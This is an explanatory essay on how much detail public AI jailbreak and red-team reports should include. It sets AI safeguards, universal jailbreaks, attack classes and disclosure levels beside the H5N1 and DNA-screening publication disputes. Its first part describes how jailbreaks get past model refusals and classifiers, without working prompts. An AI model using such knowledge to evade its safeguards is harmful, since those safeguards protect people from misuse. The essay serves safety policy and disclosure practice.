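# How much detail public jailbreak and red-team reports should contain

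## What red-team reports contain and why their detail matters

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to the US military, which by the 1960s had "red teams" standing in for the Soviet Union. Today AI companies red-team their own models, and government institutes, nonprofits, academics and amateurs test them too. Many of these testers publish what they find.

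Developers will struggle to fix a flaw if a jailbreak or red-team report lacks the detail they need to reproduce it, and outsiders cannot check the report's claims without evidence. But that evidence may also give someone a working method for misusing the model.

### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Much of this testing targets a model's safeguards, the measures a developer takes to stop misuse. The most common, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, are training the model to refuse malicious requests and monitoring conversations to catch harmful answers before the user sees them. The monitor is often a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Some developers also look for malicious users and ban them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists blocking and monitoring along with two other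 layers: training that shapes how a model behaves, and sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what the model can reach.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. In many jailbreaks, somebody just gets one offensive sentence out of a chatbot and posts a screenshot. A universal jailbreak is reusable and works on most harmful requests in a domain. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK institute's testing, compares it to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information out of a model. Somebody with a serious harmful project would need a universal jailbreak, because such a project takes many exchanges with the model.

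The UK institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by late 2025, but the effort required varied widely. Against one model's defences on biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an attack that was already public. An expert testing a model released six months later had to invent a new attack, which took more than seven hours. Because the two models had different defences, the comparison does not show how much time publication saves an attacker.

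### The method and the output

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a standardised test from an AI engineering consortium, distinguishes the hazard, which is the kind of harm a model might help with, from the attack, which is the mechanism that gets the model to help. Testers can use the same attack to probe many hazards, and can try many attacks for a single hazard.

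A red-team report can contain two kinds of sensitive content. One is the attack method, down to the exact prompts and code. The other is the harmful output the attack produced, such as a passage about a weapon or a piece of malicious software.

Published jailbreak methods and harmful outputs stay dangerous for different lengths of time. A method is dangerous while it works, and a company that hosts its own model can usually block it after learning of it. A harmful output remains just as dangerous after the fix, because people can read it without the model, although an output that merely repeats a textbook poses little danger to begin with. But anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and the UK institute points out that developers cannot patch a model they no longer host, so a method that works on such a model keeps working indefinitely.

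Testers can't simply leave the model's output out of their reports, because it is their best evidence. Someone competent has to read the harmful text to establish that a jailbreak is serious. Maple and colleagues relay the objection that the usual way of counting successes can include responses in which the model doesn't refuse but gives an attacker little useful help. The UK institute similarly cautions that a model's compliance in its own tests does not show that the information is accurate or that a novice could follow it.

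Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, describe one attempt to manage this. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the company now called SpaceXAI. The report included screenshots of harmful answers, with details removed from the evidence that the model had given guidance on a chemical weapon. The company sent only an automated reply.

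### Five levels of detail

The scale below sorts the contents of a report by how specific they are. It was created for this reference and is not a standard in the field.

1. **A weakness exists.** The reader learns that somebody got past a model's safeguards.
2. **Severity and success rates.** The reader learns how much harm the attack could do, how often it works, and perhaps what it costs in time or money.
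3. **The general class of attack.** Role-play and encoding are two such classes.
4. **The mechanism.** The reader learns which part of the safeguards gives way, and why.
5. **Working material.** The reader gets exact prompts, code or full harmful outputs.

Operational detail, the part of a report that lets a reader carry out the attack, is mostly at level 5. However, a skilled reader may be able to carry out the attack knowing only the mechanism.

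Much of what is currently published gives only success rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a public table of test results for each model, though the company keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. In November 2026 it estimated the chance that a single jailbreak attempt would break the chemical-weapons safeguards at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, measures cost instead. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it tested four models in the same way and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed also grading jailbreaks' severity by capability gained,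 scope and ease of use, as Ferreira reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026).

Numbers like these need careful reading. "Held" meant that FAR.AI's search had found no universal jailbreak, and within a week Barton-Cooper and Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, were writing about a universal jailbreak that had drawn cyberattack help from GPT-5.6 Sol. A success rate also means little without a baseline. Maple and colleagues got unsafe answers to 11.08% of plain harmful requests and 18.65% of jailbroken ones, averaged over eight open-weight models. A reader who saw only the higher figure would overestimate how much the jailbreaks added.

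Other reports describe only the class of attack. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, names the general kinds of framing that worked but withholds the exact wording. The author offers the wording to researchers who ask, so they can get far more detail than the public.

Feffer and colleagues looked at six early red-teaming exercises and found that the organisers of only three had shared specific examples of harmful behaviour. One of the three released a complete dataset of 38,961 attacks. The researchers found no common standard for what to disclose, and proposed that red-teamers should at least say who will see a report and justify whatever they withhold or delay.

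A report can include one level of detail and leave out a less specific one. Maple and colleagues published results for broad classes of attack, pooled across all eight models. They withheld each model's score on each hazard, which is less specific on the scale above, because they could not yet attach proper margins of error to such sensitive scores. The levels also don't measure how long or thorough a document is. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), which discusses evaluators working inside AI companies, sets out four options for public disclosure: no information, a statement that the review took place, a summary report, and a detailed report. A detailed report could spend a hundred pages on a company's practices without including a working prompt.

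### Who reads the reports

The developer of the attacked model has the strongest case for receiving details, because it must reproduce the failure and then test a fix, and a vague complaint does little to help with either. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that the feedback forms built into Google's product let them flag a particular answer but not describe the method that produced it.

Rival developers want nearly the same material, because one attack may work on several companies' models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the paper behind FAR.AI's ranking, gives a further reason, which is that an attacker stopped by one model's safeguards can look for a weaker model. Rivals often don't get this material. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain about the confidentiality terms of bounty programmes, in which developers pay outsiders for reporting flaws, because the terms leave it unclear whether a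 tester may warn a second company about the same jailbreak.

Exact prompts are ideal for other researchers who want to check a result and build on it. Maple and colleagues note that the makers of JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, require anyone who submits an attack to release it openly. Maple and colleagues also give a reason for restraint other than misuse, which is that developers can train their models against published prompts and so raise their scores without making the models more robust.

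Regulators need to know how often and how badly safeguards fail, and how long companies take to fix them, preferably from a source other than the companies. Any single prompt is less useful to them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent clearinghouse publish those figures in aggregate. They also propose rewriting the confidentiality terms so that testers could always notify a government.

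Users mostly want help choosing a model. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index for that purpose in December. Models score higher on it for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones. To choose a model, users only need to know that a jailbreak exists, how severe it is and how often it succeeds.

Attackers read public reports as well. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reporting that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. Such readers most want attacks that still work, and old ones sometimes do. For *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI took a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model and found that it worked unchanged on the successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Less specific information, such as a ranking of safeguards, can also help attackers. It can show them where to start, just as it can show a cautious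 company which models to avoid.

### Information hazards

The usual vocabulary for this problem comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Of the many kinds in the paper, three matter most here, and the example of a parent who has locked a child's birthday presents in a cupboard can illustrate all three.

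A data hazard comes from specific details. In the cupboard's case, that is a slip of paper with the code to the lock.

An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. For example, a cousin tells a child that people tend to use birthdays as codes, and the child works out the code from that.

An attention hazard is the risk created by drawing attention to something that was never secret. For example, a child might walk past a cupboard every day without thinking about it until a parent says to keep away from it.

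Working prompts and full harmful outputs are data hazards, while the class and mechanism of an attack are idea hazards. The mere news that an attack exists can also be an idea hazard, because proof that something is possible can encourage others to attempt it, as Bostrom observes of the nuclear bomb. How much that news adds depends on what attackers already believed. They learn little from one more announcement when testers have broken every model they tried, but they may learn a good deal if the model had a reputation for resisting attacks.

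Attention hazards are harder to place because they can arise at any level, even from facts that are already public. Secrecy can also create them. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it may conclude that the hidden information is valuable, and a blacked-out passage is easy to notice. Bostrom catalogues these harms but does not weigh them against the benefits of openness. Calling a jailbreak report an information hazard identifies a risk of publishing it but does not settle whether to publish it.

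### Dual use and the comparison with biology

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines dual-use science roughly as knowledge that people can apply both for good and for harm, with biological and chemical weapons as its examples of misuse. A red-team finding fits this definition well because developers can use it to fix a safeguard and attackers can use it to bypass one.

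Biology is the usual comparison partly because biologists have argued about publication for longer, especially in the 2011–2012 dispute over two papers on H5N1 influenza. The most extreme risks are also similar. Bostrom's first example of a data hazard is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and Maple and colleagues scrutinised mass-casualty weapons especially closely because the worst outcome would be catastrophic and hard to contain, and a lack of specialised knowledge is the main barrier to it.

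Red-teaming now overlaps with biosecurity. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released new models with additional safeguards after they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Some of the harmful output that red-teamers collect is therefore itself biological information.

The comparison with pathogens suits dangerous outputs better than jailbreak methods, because nobody can patch a pathogen or a dangerous text that is already in circulation. A jailbreak that a developer can patch is more like a software bug. Barton-Cooper and Gleave take their model for disclosure from computer security, where a coordinating centre founded in 1988 receives reports of flaws, helps to arrange repairs and arranges delays before publication.

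### Four positions

Advocates of full publication would print working attacks, including prompts and code, so that anyone can verify them and build defences. Others would publish the findings, their severity and often the class of attack, but omit the details needed to repeat the attack. Supporters of coordinated disclosure would tell the affected developer first, and the public after a fix or an agreed delay. Supporters of managed access would give the full report only to readers whose identity and purpose have been checked, and a summary to everyone else.

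## The H5N1 papers: what was to be redacted and why the advice was reversed

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people and spreads poorly between them, but about 60% of the people known to have caught it by 2012 had died. Scientists did not know whether it could adapt to spread easily among mammals until 2011, when two research teams produced evidence that it could. In response to their manuscripts, the US government asked two journals to publish the conclusions but redact, or leave out, the details another laboratory would need to repeat the work. The request was unprecedented in the life sciences. Within four months, the government's advisers had changed their minds.

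### The two manuscripts

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded two teams, one led by Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the University of Tokyo. Each team produced a modified virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use to stand in for humans. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and submitted his paper to *Science*, while Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

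Kawaoka's virus looked the less dangerous of the two. It killed none of the ferrets, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012). Accounts differed on how deadly Fouchier's virus was. It could kill ferrets that the researchers had given high doses, but none of the ferrets that caught it through the air died, as Enemark points out in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (2017). In a report reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), experts at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting stressed that neither team had designed its study to measure how deadly or contagious its virus was, and called both studies proof-of-principle experiments.

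The main finding was that H5N1 can become able to spread among mammals. Governments could act on that, for instance by strengthening their vaccine stockpiles, without knowing how the teams had done the work. Laboratories that monitor bird flu could look for the specific mutations in samples from birds and patients, but anybody hoping to make such a virus would want to know the mutations too. On the five-level scale for red-team reports, the finding would be near level 1 and the methods and mutations at level 5. Some of the people with the strongest reasons to see the level 5 material worked in public health.

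### The advice to redact

The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the government on biological research that others might misuse, but it cannot block publication. In Enemark's account, the editors of *Science* referred Fouchier's manuscript to the NIH, which passed it to the board. Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who sat on the board, recalls in *H5N1* that White House security staff saw the manuscripts and took their concerns to the Department of Health and Human Services, the NIH's parent department, which then asked the board for advice. Both accounts may be true. In either case, the board began its review after the teams had finished and written up the experiments, which Ehrlich thinks was far too late. In 2004, the National Research Council had listed the kinds of experiment that deserved special scrutiny, and this work clearly belonged on the list.

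In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the authors publish the general conclusion but omit the methods and results that would let somebody replicate the work, including the specific mutations. It also recommended that they add more about the purpose of the research, its possible benefits to public health, and the precautions in their laboratories. The department agreed and asked the authors and journals to follow the advice.

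Board members explained their reasoning the following month in a *Science* article, reprinted in the National Academies volume. They judged that the possible harm was unusually large and outweighed the benefits of full publication. They feared that the details would help "some person, organization, or government" to develop a similar virus. They also worried about accidents, since publication might lead more laboratories to handle such viruses, but *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, a 2024 retrospective, treats that concern as secondary in the board's first review.

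In CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011), Paul Keim, the board's chairman, said he expected the details to get out eventually, as those of nuclear bombs had. He wanted to give vaccine and drug developers a head start and allow time for a wider discussion, and he described the advice as a request to postpone publication. That would make the redaction similar to an embargo, an agreed delay before a finding is made public, although the advice set no date for releasing the rest.

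Fouchier and two colleagues replied that a person with bad intentions would not need their manuscript, because other scientists had already published ways of making similar viruses. This is a common argument against withholding anything, and it has some force here, since the WHO's experts agreed that the methods were not new. Enemark answers that a paper not only releases data but also gathers scattered information, puts it in order and explains it, which can save a reader a good deal of time and skill. A paper that combines steps already in print may therefore still add something.

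### The search for a way to share the details

The board proposed redacting the public paper, but Keim explained that people with a legitimate need to know should still get the omitted details, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. The US government therefore promised to set up a secure way to provide them.

The journals made their cooperation conditional on the second part. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said his response would depend on whether the government produced a written, transparent plan for getting the omitted information to every responsible scientist who asked for it. Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, also insisted that flu researchers be able to get the full details. CIDRAP News reported that Fouchier's team disagreed with the advice but "grudgingly" prepared a redacted version.

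On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments to make H5N1 spread more easily in mammals and in experiments with the viruses that already did. They later extended the pause, which lasted until January 2013. It applied to research, whereas board members had discussed a moratorium on communicating such results. The journals held back the papers separately.

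The WHO then invited 22 people to Geneva for two days in mid-February, where they read the full and redacted versions of both manuscripts under tight security. They also tried to work out how restricted sharing would operate. Someone would have to set the criteria for access, run the system, send the material securely to laboratories around the world, and keep every recipient from passing it on. No such system existed, and the participants did not think anyone could build one quickly, given the complex national and international laws involved. They agreed that redaction was not viable for these two papers when the public health need was urgent. From a public health perspective, they preferred full publication, after a review of the safety questions and an effort to explain the work to the public. They acknowledged that the world might need a system for restricted sharing in future.

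Some participants also objected that redaction would not hide much, because the methods were familiar and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. Richard Ebright, a biodefence expert at Rutgers University, told Butler in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* that many flu researchers had already seen the papers. These points are weaker than they look, because expert virologists were not the board's main worry. David Franz, a board member whom Enemark quotes, was concerned about giving information to amateurs or terrorists. Leaving out details that a specialist could work out may still stop them. The objection about time was stronger, but it applied to the winter of 2012 and would not rule out a system built in advance.

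The meeting is also limited as evidence because its participants were, by Butler's description, mainly flu researchers. In a letter printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), six Dutch ministers and state secretaries complained to their parliament that no experts in security or non-proliferation had attended. They asked for a separate assessment of the risk that publication would help weapons to spread, and said that four options remained open: publishing everything, giving everything to a limited group, publishing a part, or publishing nothing. David Fidler, a specialist in security law, pointed out to Butler that the meeting had not ended the deadlock, since Keim and the US government's representatives still opposed full publication.

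Meanwhile, export law was making it difficult to share the manuscripts. The Dutch government had to issue a licence, with strict conditions, before the Geneva participants could discuss the details. When the NSABB met again in March, its international experts needed special licences from both the US and Dutch governments. WGBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012) adds that these experts could read the new versions only on paper and had to return the copies. Showing two manuscripts to one room of invited experts was already this difficult, so a standing service for surveillance laboratories in dozens of countries was a long way off.

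### The votes of March 2012

The board met on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. Members questioned Fouchier and Kawaoka, heard from public health officials, flu specialists, journal editors and security experts, and received a classified briefing. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favour of communicating the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's.

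According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board favoured unrestricted publication unless a reader could directly misuse the information to create a significant and near-term risk to public health and safety, or unless the risks were so large that no benefit could justify them. Much of the disagreement was over whether the data were "immediately enabling", meaning that someone could use the manuscript as written to do harm in the near term. That test is narrower than asking whether the information could ever contribute to harm. Even the majority accepted that both papers still raised concerns about misuse.

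The majority's main reason was that the data failed this test. The mutations in the manuscripts did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority thought Fouchier's mutations did make the virus spread through the air, and that the result appeared to be as dangerous as the strain he started from, which often kills people. It therefore called his data "immediately and directly enabling". It was less worried about Kawaoka's paper because his team used less virulent strains.

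So the two sides disagreed about a matter of fact, how dangerous Fouchier's virus was. His clarifications favoured the majority. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* (Swazo, 2013) describes a presentation in which Fouchier said that the virus spread less readily than pandemic or seasonal flu, and that ferrets with earlier exposure to seasonal flu did not die from it. Some of the board's infectious disease specialists were still worried because the virus had gained a new kind of host and a new way of spreading. Critics outside the board doubted that ferrets were a good guide to humans, which nobody could test directly. The studies had not been designed to measure deadliness even in ferrets, so both the majority and the minority were drawing firm conclusions from thin evidence.

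The second reason was that the data could help surveillance. The majority thought that knowing the mutations could help laboratories monitor viruses in birds, people and other mammals, judge which strains posed the greatest risk, and choose strains for vaccines, though it acknowledged that these ideas needed more research. The minority answered that H5N1 might evolve differently in nature than in a laboratory, so a list of laboratory mutations could distract people from the ones that mattered. It also doubted that the existing surveillance system could detect a highly transmissible virus before it spread. It thought the information might be useful one day but did not expect the full benefits soon.

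Enemark notices a tension between the majority's first two reasons. If the modified virus was milder than people had feared, then publishing was less risky, but preparing for such a virus was also less valuable. The majority could have replied that the same mutations might appear in a wild strain that was deadlier than the laboratory one. That reply would hold only if laboratory mutations were a good guide to wild ones, which the minority doubted.

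The third reason was international cooperation. Preparing for a pandemic depends on countries sharing viruses and data, and many of the samples come from poorer countries where H5N1 circulates. The majority feared that these countries would see the United States as hiding information that could protect them, and would share less in response. A WHO agreement on sharing flu viruses and the resulting benefits had taken effect only in May 2011, after years of difficult negotiation. The minority did not dispute that cooperation mattered, and replied only that the benefits were unlikely to arrive in full in the near term. That does not really answer the concern, because a country that feels cheated may stop sending samples even if the withheld data would not have been immediately useful.

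The majority also noted that both teams had worked under rigorous safety conditions. This offered some reassurance about the original experiments but had little bearing on what a reader might do with the papers.

### Explaining the reversal

It is hard to say how much each new development contributed to the reversal. The most visible was that both authors had revised their manuscripts to clarify their results, which made the viruses seem less dangerous than many people had concluded from the first versions and the press coverage. The revisions probably mattered most for Kawaoka's paper, on which the board moved from unanimous support for redaction to unanimous support for publication.

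The board also had evidence it could not publish, including new data on the spread and natural evolution of H5N1 and the security information in the classified briefing. The majority said the field data showed why specific mutations were worth understanding, which strengthened the surveillance argument. The Dutch ministers had written in their letter of 7 March that some of the mutations under study already occurred in nature, but otherwise outsiders had to trust the board's account. Ehrlich thinks the secrecy damaged the board more generally. Members had sworn to keep the discussions confidential, so they did not answer inaccurate leaks or commentary from people who had not read the manuscripts.

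There was also no system for sharing the redacted details. The majority did not list this as a reason to publish, but it ruled out the option the board had preferred in December. Without such a system, redaction would have kept the mutations from surveillance laboratories altogether. For members who wanted those laboratories to have the data, publication was now the only practical way to provide it. In the same report, the board urged the government to build a controlled-access system quickly because it expected that other results would soon need one.

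The board also changed how it framed the question. In January its members wrote that the harms of publication exceeded the benefits. In March they began from a presumption in favour of publishing and asked whether the danger was direct and near-term. The board said it had drawn on frameworks it had developed earlier, so this may not have been a deliberate change of standard. But a member unsure about the balance of harms and benefits could more easily vote for publication under the March wording.

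Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, wrote in a leaked letter that the government had chosen the agenda and speakers to get the first recommendation overturned. CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) reported the accusation; Osterholm directs the research centre that publishes CIDRAP News. Enemark recounts that Francis Collins, the NIH's director, briefed the board in March on the political problems with redaction, including the danger to the virus-sharing agreement. None of this shows that the majority's reasons were bad, but the NIH had paid for the research. Ehrlich, who does not repeat Osterholm's charge, argues that a funding agency has an inherent conflict of interest when the board discusses publishing work that the agency thought important enough to support.

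### Material to keep out of Fouchier's paper

The board voted 12 to 6 to approve Fouchier's manuscript but asked for several scientific clarifications, which it did not describe publicly. It also said that the paper should not add information that would enable someone to construct a highly dangerous virus that could spread through the air between mammals.

The second request apparently concerned something that was not in the manuscript. Osterholm wrote in his letter that Fouchier had told the board about a further result he had not written up. CIDRAP News thought the board was probably referring to this result, though Osterholm would not confirm it. If so, the majority was willing to publish everything in the paper but wanted Fouchier to add nothing more dangerous. Osterholm complained that this "kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript."

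The majority was at least consistent, because its members still accepted that some results were too dangerous to print and had concluded only that these were not. On 20 April Collins announced that he and the health secretary agreed with the board. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May. *Science* could not yet publish Fouchier's, because the Dutch government had to decide whether he could send it abroad.

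### The Dutch export licence

The debate in the United States had surprised the Dutch government. *Gain-of-Function Debate* (van der Bruggen, 2015) recounts that the government had no advisory board like the NSABB and no law on dangerous publications, and that officials saw an export licence as the only tool available. A 2009 European Union regulation restricts exports of a list of items with both civil and military uses. The list includes highly pathogenic H5 bird flu viruses, and the restrictions also cover the technical information needed to produce listed items. Read this way, the regulation made emailing the manuscript to a journal in Washington an export. No European government had applied the regulation to a scientific paper before.

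CIDRAP News reported in *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* that Fouchier vowed never to apply for an export licence because he did not want to create a precedent. Publishing without one carried a maximum penalty of six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. Henk Bleker, the state secretary responsible, told the lower house of the Dutch parliament that the rule was a licensing requirement, not a ban on publication.

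On 23 April the government held the broader discussion that it had found lacking in Geneva. According to a later letter to the Tweede Kamer, thirty experts in public health, science, security and non-proliferation met behind closed doors in The Hague, though the organisers did not ask them for a recommendation. Fouchier applied for a licence under protest the next day and received it three days later. Announcing the decision in *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, Bleker (2012) cited the NSABB's positive advice and the US government's acceptance of it. The Dutch government had the legal power that the American board lacked, but it relied partly on the board's judgement when using it. *Science* published the paper in June.

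Erasmus Medical Center went to court anyway to contest the need for a licence. It relied on the regulation's exemptions for information already in the public domain and for basic scientific research. The district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments in September 2013. It found that Fouchier had gone beyond known methods by identifying which genetic changes were needed, and took *Science*'s willingness to publish the paper as a sign that it contained something new. The judges also rejected the basic research exemption because they considered making H5N1 airborne "a practical goal", in the words of CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. They added that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic, since that would weaken the state's duty to stop biological weapons from spreading.

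The finding on novelty put Fouchier in an awkward position, because researchers must show that their work is new to publish in a leading journal, but that it is not new to qualify for the public-domain exemption. He also warned that the ruling could require licences for hundreds of papers a year across the European Union, on every pathogen in the regulation. Yet the list did not include H7N9, a different bird flu that had infected 135 people in China that year, so he could continue his research on it without a licence. Regulation based on a fixed list will always cover some routine papers on listed organisms and miss some new threats.

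In mid-2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling without deciding whether the regulation applied. Fouchier had asked for a licence and received it without conditions, so the court could not improve his position. Charatsis (2016), in *Interferences between non-proliferation and science*, explains that wanting to settle the law for future cases was not enough to bring an appeal. On this reasoning, a court would probably rule on the regulation's scope only if the government refused a licence or prosecuted somebody for publishing without one.

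The Dutch government nevertheless felt vindicated, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). Van der Bruggen, however, thought the legal basis for such licences was still unclear. Van der Bruggen's view seems more accurate, because an annulled judgment is weak support for a policy.

Enemark's objection is more practical. Even if the regulation did apply, the government could only allow full publication or forbid it, when the uncertainty called for something in between. He proposes a permit to send the complete findings to named recipients. In effect, this would have been the sharing system that the Americans had failed to build, with export law as its basis instead of an obstacle.

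### Later evidence

The minority predicted that the benefits for surveillance would be slow to arrive. Five years after publication, Adam, Magee and colleagues (2017), in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?*, argued that the expected benefits had "yet to materialize" while significant risks remained. ("Gain of function" is the usual name for experiments that give a virus new properties.)

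Other scientists describe the findings being used. *Back to the Future*, a 2018 review of lessons from the 1918 pandemic, cites both H5N1 papers among the experiments that help researchers judge whether a new flu virus could cause a pandemic. It reports that the WHO's global flu surveillance network uses this kind of information to assess risk rapidly when a worrying virus turns up in animals or infects a person. *Influenza Gain-of-Function Experiments* (Schultz-Cherry, Webby and colleagues, 2014), written by researchers at WHO flu centres, also discusses a role for such experiments in choosing vaccine viruses.

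These accounts conflict less than they appear to. The 2018 review describes how a laboratory can consult a list of known mutations after somebody has found a suspicious virus, which supports the majority's claim that the data would improve risk assessment. The minority's doubt was mainly about an earlier step, finding a dangerous virus before it has spread, and a list of mutations doesn't help with a virus that nobody has sampled. The review itself warns that surveillance succeeds only if it covers enough of the world. The general statement that a network uses the information does not show that publication brought the larger benefit. Showing that would require a case in which recognising one of these mutations changed what health authorities did and the change prevented illness.

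The fear of misuse is even harder to test. A few years without an attack would be little evidence that the minority was wrong, because biological attacks are rare whether or not a method is published, and a paper can help an attacker long after publication. Critics have also argued that a written method conveys less than the board assumed, since the work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain only by practice.

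Redaction might not have kept the details secret for long. Fouchier said in March 2012 that his team and Kawaoka's had independently found some of the same mutations, which shocked both of them. If two groups could get overlapping results at about the same time, a third might soon have done so too. This fits Keim's original argument that redaction would gain time, but makes it seem less likely that the details could have been kept secret permanently.

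The later use of the findings also doesn't settle whether the public needed to see them. In December 2011, the board had wanted a system for sharing them with readers like the laboratories in the WHO's network. If that system had existed, the laboratories could have checked new viruses for the same mutations even if the published papers had omitted those mutations.

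## Other biosecurity decisions to publish or withhold, from 1918 influenza to the 2026 policy

Other papers alarmed biosecurity experts both before and after the H5N1 papers. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* lists several from the early 2000s. One showed how to reconstruct the extinct 1918 influenza virus, which had killed an estimated 50 million people. Another modelled an attack on the US milk supply with botulinum toxin. Journals published both in 2005, though *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* delayed the milk paper by about a month after the US Department of Health and Human Services asked it not to publish. The milk paper is closer to a red-team report than the H5N1 papers are, because it concerned a weakness that the system's operators could address.

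Although the 1918 work was published, US law restricts who may possess, use or transfer the reconstructed virus, one of 68 types of dangerous agents and toxins covered by these rules. The restrictions help against somebody who would have to get the virus from a laboratory, but less against somebody able to make it.

In 2013 scientists withheld the genetic sequence of a botulinum toxin, then released it later. In 2018 another team published its synthesis of horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, so all four cases ended in publication.

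### Microsoft's paper on DNA screening

Researchers led by Microsoft published their findings in *Science* in October 2025 but gave the most sensitive data and code to an outside organisation, which decides who may see them.

Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to catch requests for dangerous sequences. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and colleagues found that AI tools for designing proteins could produce altered versions of toxins that the software missed. According to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, they first noticed the problem while preparing for a workshop in October 2023. At the workshop, the biosecurity lead of the White House's National Security Council told them they probably didn't want to distribute their paper.

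In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz compares the flaw to a "zero-day" in computer security, a vulnerability that people keep confidential until a patch is in place. The team worked confidentially with other organisations for ten months to understand the weakness and improve the screening, and published only after the improvements were in wide use.

After the patches, the team still had to decide how much to publish, because the methods might help somebody get past a screening system. It consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted everything published so that other researchers could reproduce and build on the work, while others urged restraint.

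The team chose managed access. Researchers who want the restricted material apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, and give their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement with confidentiality terms before receiving anything. IBBIS holds the material in tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most critical software, and can declassify it when the risk subsides. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme indefinitely, and another organisation will take over if IBBIS cannot continue.

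Microsoft's arrangement settles who sets the criteria and who runs the system, which the 2012 Geneva meeting on H5N1 could not do. It relies largely on recipients' signed promise not to pass the material on. Its task was also easier because the team had two years to prepare and the DNA companies already had their patches, so nobody had to wait for IBBIS to approve a request before fixing the flaw. Flu surveillance laboratories would have needed the H5N1 mutations much more urgently.

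Horvitz believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard, and he recommends the approach to other fields. But he helped design the scheme, and Microsoft pays for it. Figures on how many researchers have applied, how long they waited, and whether any have reproduced the work would be better evidence than his recommendation.

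### From the manuscript to the grant

These decisions all concerned completed research. After the H5N1 dispute, the US government tried to address the risks earlier, when deciding whether to fund an experiment. For policies up to 2024, the table draws on *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025). Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is legitimate life-science research whose results others could directly misapply to cause serious harm.

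| Year | Policy | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Federal DURC policy | Agencies review proposals that involve any of 15 pathogens and toxins and any of seven worrying effects |
| 2013 | H5N1 framework | The health department must approve certain flu experiments before its agencies can fund them |
| 2014 | Institutional DURC policy; funding pause | Universities and other institutions must oversee DURC; the government stops funding some work on flu, SARS and MERS viruses |
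| 2017 | Guidance on potential pandemic pathogens | Review depends on what an experiment is likely to create, whichever pathogen it starts with |
| 2024 | Combined policy | One policy replaces the earlier ones and applies across the government |
| 2026 | Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research | The government bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research |

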